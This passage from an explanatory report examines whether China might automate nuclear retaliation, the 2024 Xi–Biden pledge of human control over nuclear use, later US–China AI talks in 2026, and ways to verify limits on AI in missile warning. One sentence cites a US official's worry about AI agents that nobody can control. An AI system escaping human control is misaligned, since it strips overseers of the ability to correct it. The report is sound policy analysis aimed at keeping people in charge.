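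China has a similar motive to build an automatic system, because a submarine-launched missile could kill its leaders before they gave an order. But Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has one. Xi's tight control over the nuclear forces supports their view, though not conclusively. A leader who distrusts his generals may be just as reluctant to trust a program. However, a program cannot take bribes or disobey orders, which might appeal to a leader who fears disloyalty.

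China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is a more practical obstacle, as it is to launching on warning. This obstacle will shrink if China arms more of its silo missiles in peacetime.

Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI if they are confident that they can retaliate after an attack. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test this. If he is right, China's larger arsenal should make automatic retaliation less attractive, because more of its missiles would survive even if its leaders waited to respond.

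China could still come close to automatic retaliation without deciding to adopt it. Software might merge the sensor data, report an attack and list the launch options, leaving a leader three minutes to choose one. The leader would still give the order, but would have almost no chance of discovering that the software was wrong. Saalman told Gady in 2018 that machine learning, in China or elsewhere, might speed up a nuclear exchange so much that people would have no time to intervene.

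## Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader with three minutes to act on a computer program's advice would still be keeping that promise. The agreement's value depends on what they agreed to and on what the Chinese government has said since.

### Four official texts

Saalman quotes four texts that show how China's position has developed.

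| Text | What it asks for | Does the AI passage name nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper for a UN weapons conference, December 2021 | Human control of "relevant weapon systems", and efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time | No |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, especially from major countries | No |
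| Statement by Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| White paper on arms control, November 2025 | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking "ultimate responsibility" | No |

China presented the 2021 paper at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The "relevant" systems were therefore probably robotic weapons rather than nuclear missiles. But China also warned in the paper that military AI could damage "global strategic balance and stability", as Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

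The 2024 statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report. China's summary of the meeting made the same point. Saalman traces the statement to the two governments' AI talks in Geneva that May, but Reuters reported that those talks probably did not address nuclear decisions. Officials may never have discussed in detail what "human control" meant, and Saalman finds China's definition unclear.

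Saalman describes the 2025 wording as a return to a broader formula. It could also be read as a retreat. A white paper on arms control was an obvious place to repeat the nuclear promise, but the government did not repeat it. The word "relevant" lets China decide which weapons the wording covers. The passage Saalman quotes also lacks the 2021 language about suspending a system at any time.

However, the passage concerns military AI in general, and "all relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear ones. That phrase may cover more than the 2024 promise, because control of a weapons system could extend to its sensors and software. Leaving out a sentence is also weak evidence of a change in policy. The United States included human control over nuclear decisions in the first version of its 2023 political declaration on military AI and dropped it from the final version, although its policy had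 not changed.

The white paper is therefore more likely a general text than a sign that China is retreating from its nuclear promise. Still, China has not made the promise part of its standard language and did not repeat it in its public statements in 2026.

### Where things stood in late 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

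In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng spent 12 hours preparing for the next summit. Bessent wanted an "incident line" for emergencies. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* lists the threats he had in mind as AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups; he did not mention nuclear command.

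Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later. Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The announcement, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), set the next exchange for November at the latest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy nevertheless concluded in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

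The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two governments' accounts differed. Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. Xi instead calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase from a passage about AI in general in China's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's Chinese-language report is no more specific.

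China may have agreed to more in private than it wanted to publish, or Bessent may have read too much into a general remark. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers more weapons than the 2024 promise, since a large conventional missile strike would count as a major military operation. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who only types in the coordinates a program has chosen is still involved in the attack.

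Also in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces that sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments. The summary in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* covers fuel supplies and UN reform but does not mention AI.

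The promise of talks is still notable because China has long resisted formal nuclear negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, called the statement "a reasonable down payment on stability". China and the United States now have an AI dialogue and a promised nuclear dialogue. Either could cover AI in nuclear command, but neither is required to, and no plans to do so have been announced.

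### What the 2024 promise covers

Xi and Biden's promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy, set out in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is broader. It keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In a launch on warning, the American policy would therefore also cover critical actions before and after the decision to launch.

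| Step | Does the 2024 promise require human control? | Does the 2022 American policy require a human in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking a missile | No | Yes, where critical to the decision |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | No | Yes |
| Listing and ranking the options | No | Yes |
| Deciding to launch | Yes | Yes |
| Sending the order | Unclear | Yes |
| Firing the missiles | Unclear | Yes |

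The way a program ranks options can shape a decision as much as a false alarm can. Suppose it compares four responses to a reported attack: waiting, sending out the mobile launchers, firing some of the silo missiles, and firing all of them. If it ranks them by how many missiles escape destruction, waiting will always come last. A leader who looks only at the top two will still control the decision, but won't consider waiting, which is the safest response if the alarm is false.

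The promise also does not specify when the person must decide. During a crisis, a leader might order a computer to launch if sensors report an attack and nobody in the capital answers. A person would have made that decision, though perhaps days earlier and without knowing what the sensors would report. A stricter promise would require a person to decide after the alarm, with each sensor's report available.

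The American formula has weaknesses too. A person can be "in the loop" while doing little more than watching a screen, and outsiders cannot check how much that person understands. Saalman notes that the Trump administration did not publish a new posture review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy still stands.

In a review of Chinese writing, *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) lists human control with two other factors that could affect whether nuclear weapons are used: whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI shifts the balance between attack and defence. A promise of human control would not stop better tracking from endangering China's launchers.

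### Why China stays outside the wider declarations

Governments at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) issued a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. Saalman counts 58 signatories to the first document and 63 to the second, and writes that China joined neither. But news reports in 2023 listed China as a supporter of the Call to Action, so her account is more reliable for the Blueprint. China has also not joined the American political declaration.

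Chinese official texts describe the kind of agreement China wants more clearly than its reasons for refusing these. In its 2023 initiative, China supports UN discussions on AI and objects to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In 2024 UN talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that classifying some of these weapons as unacceptable would require a legal instrument to prohibit them. The REAIM documents are voluntary and come from outside the UN. But a preference for binding law cannot fully explain China's refusal, because its statement with Biden was not binding either.

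Saalman describes the summits as Western-driven, even with South Korea as a co-host. The timing of China's decisions gives some support to the explanation that it objected to the forum. In September 2024 China declined the Blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later it accepted a similar sentence in a meeting between two equals. However, the Blueprint used the broader American formula, which includes actions that inform a nuclear decision. China may have objected to the forum, to the extra commitment, or to both.

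Distrust is another possible reason. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told WFTV that a country has little incentive to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that its competitor will do the same. She was discussing AI rules between China and the United States, and her point applies less to voluntary declarations that restrict very little. India has also not endorsed the REAIM documents or the American declaration, so refusing them does not by itself indicate a plan to automate nuclear command.

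### Proposals and what each side could verify

Lonergan argues that the new American–Chinese AI channel is best understood as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy and helps rivals communicate. The channel has no means of verification or enforcement. Saalman suggests that governments first discuss particular functions of AI, because public evidence about these is easier to compare than official policies. Four proposals would address the dangers in missile warning and launch, and they differ greatly in how well each side could check them.

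Advance notice of missile launches is the easiest promise to verify. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. China could adopt the same rule with the United States, as it already has with Russia for some launches. Infrared satellites would detect an unannounced launch, so each side could check the other's compliance, though not what the missile carried.

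The notice must also reach radar crews. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would soon launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian crews. They reported a possible attack, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear launch.

Exchanges about false alarms also have a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. China and the United States could start with old cases involving forest fires or reflected sunlight, which Chinese warning specialists already discuss in print. Each side could check those explanations against its own records of fires and the Sun's position, but it could not check a report of a failed computer chip or find out about alarms that the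 other side kept secret. Both militaries would be reluctant to share much, since the cause of a false alarm can reveal how to trigger another.

A message during an alarm would be of limited use. If Chinese satellites appeared to detect missiles rising from Wyoming, an American officer would deny the launch whether or not it was real. Exchanges before an alarm could help more by teaching Chinese crews what a false alarm looks like.

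It is unclear whether the new AI channel could carry such messages. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Economic officials negotiated the channel, but for missile warning it would have to connect military officers within minutes.

China could also declare that it will not launch unless two different types of sensor confirm an attack. By locating the radars and tracking the satellites, outsiders could verify that China had the sensors to follow this rule, but not that its officers would do so, and a secret order could suspend the rule in a crisis. The rule would still protect China from its own mistakes, even if Americans did not believe China would follow it. However, an attacker would learn from the announcement that disabling the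 radars might prevent a launch on warning. China could reduce that danger by ensuring that enough missiles would survive an attack for it to retaliate later.

Limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors would need to examine some of the most secret software either country has, and engineers could replace it after the inspection. The governments would also struggle to define the limits, because a ban on all AI might cover a program that removes noise from a radar signal. A ban on software that can order a launch by itself would be easier to define, but inspectors would have the same trouble verifying it.

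Physical limits would be more practical than promises of human control. If China agreed to keep most warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could count the warheads in storage, and people would have time to discover a software error. But China would have to admit the inspectors and give up much of its ability to launch on warning.

### Are people the larger danger?

People have made serious mistakes with nuclear weapons and missile warnings, although promises of human control are based on the assumption that people make these weapons safer. In 2007 American airmen loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them across the country, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack and warned the public of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to correct the warning. Someone who considers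 human error the larger danger could argue that good software would have caught both mistakes, and that promises of human control preserve the least reliable part of the system.

People can make a system safer even if they make more mistakes than the program they work with. Suppose that officers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, while a program wrongly confirms one in 1,000. If both must confirm an attack and their errors are independent, only one false alarm in 100,000 will get through. But if the officers simply approve whatever the program reports, one in 1,000 will get through, the same as with the program alone.

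As with two sensors, requiring both to agree also means missing more real attacks. A country that depended on launching before impact might find that unacceptable, while one that could retaliate afterwards would lose much less by waiting.

The 2024 promise does not prevent China from using AI to catch human errors. A program could detect that an exercise was running on a live warning screen, or block a launch order that lacked the right authorisation. If it could stop a launch but not start one, it would make a mistaken launch less likely. But it could also block a genuine order, so China would need to let several people acting together override it.
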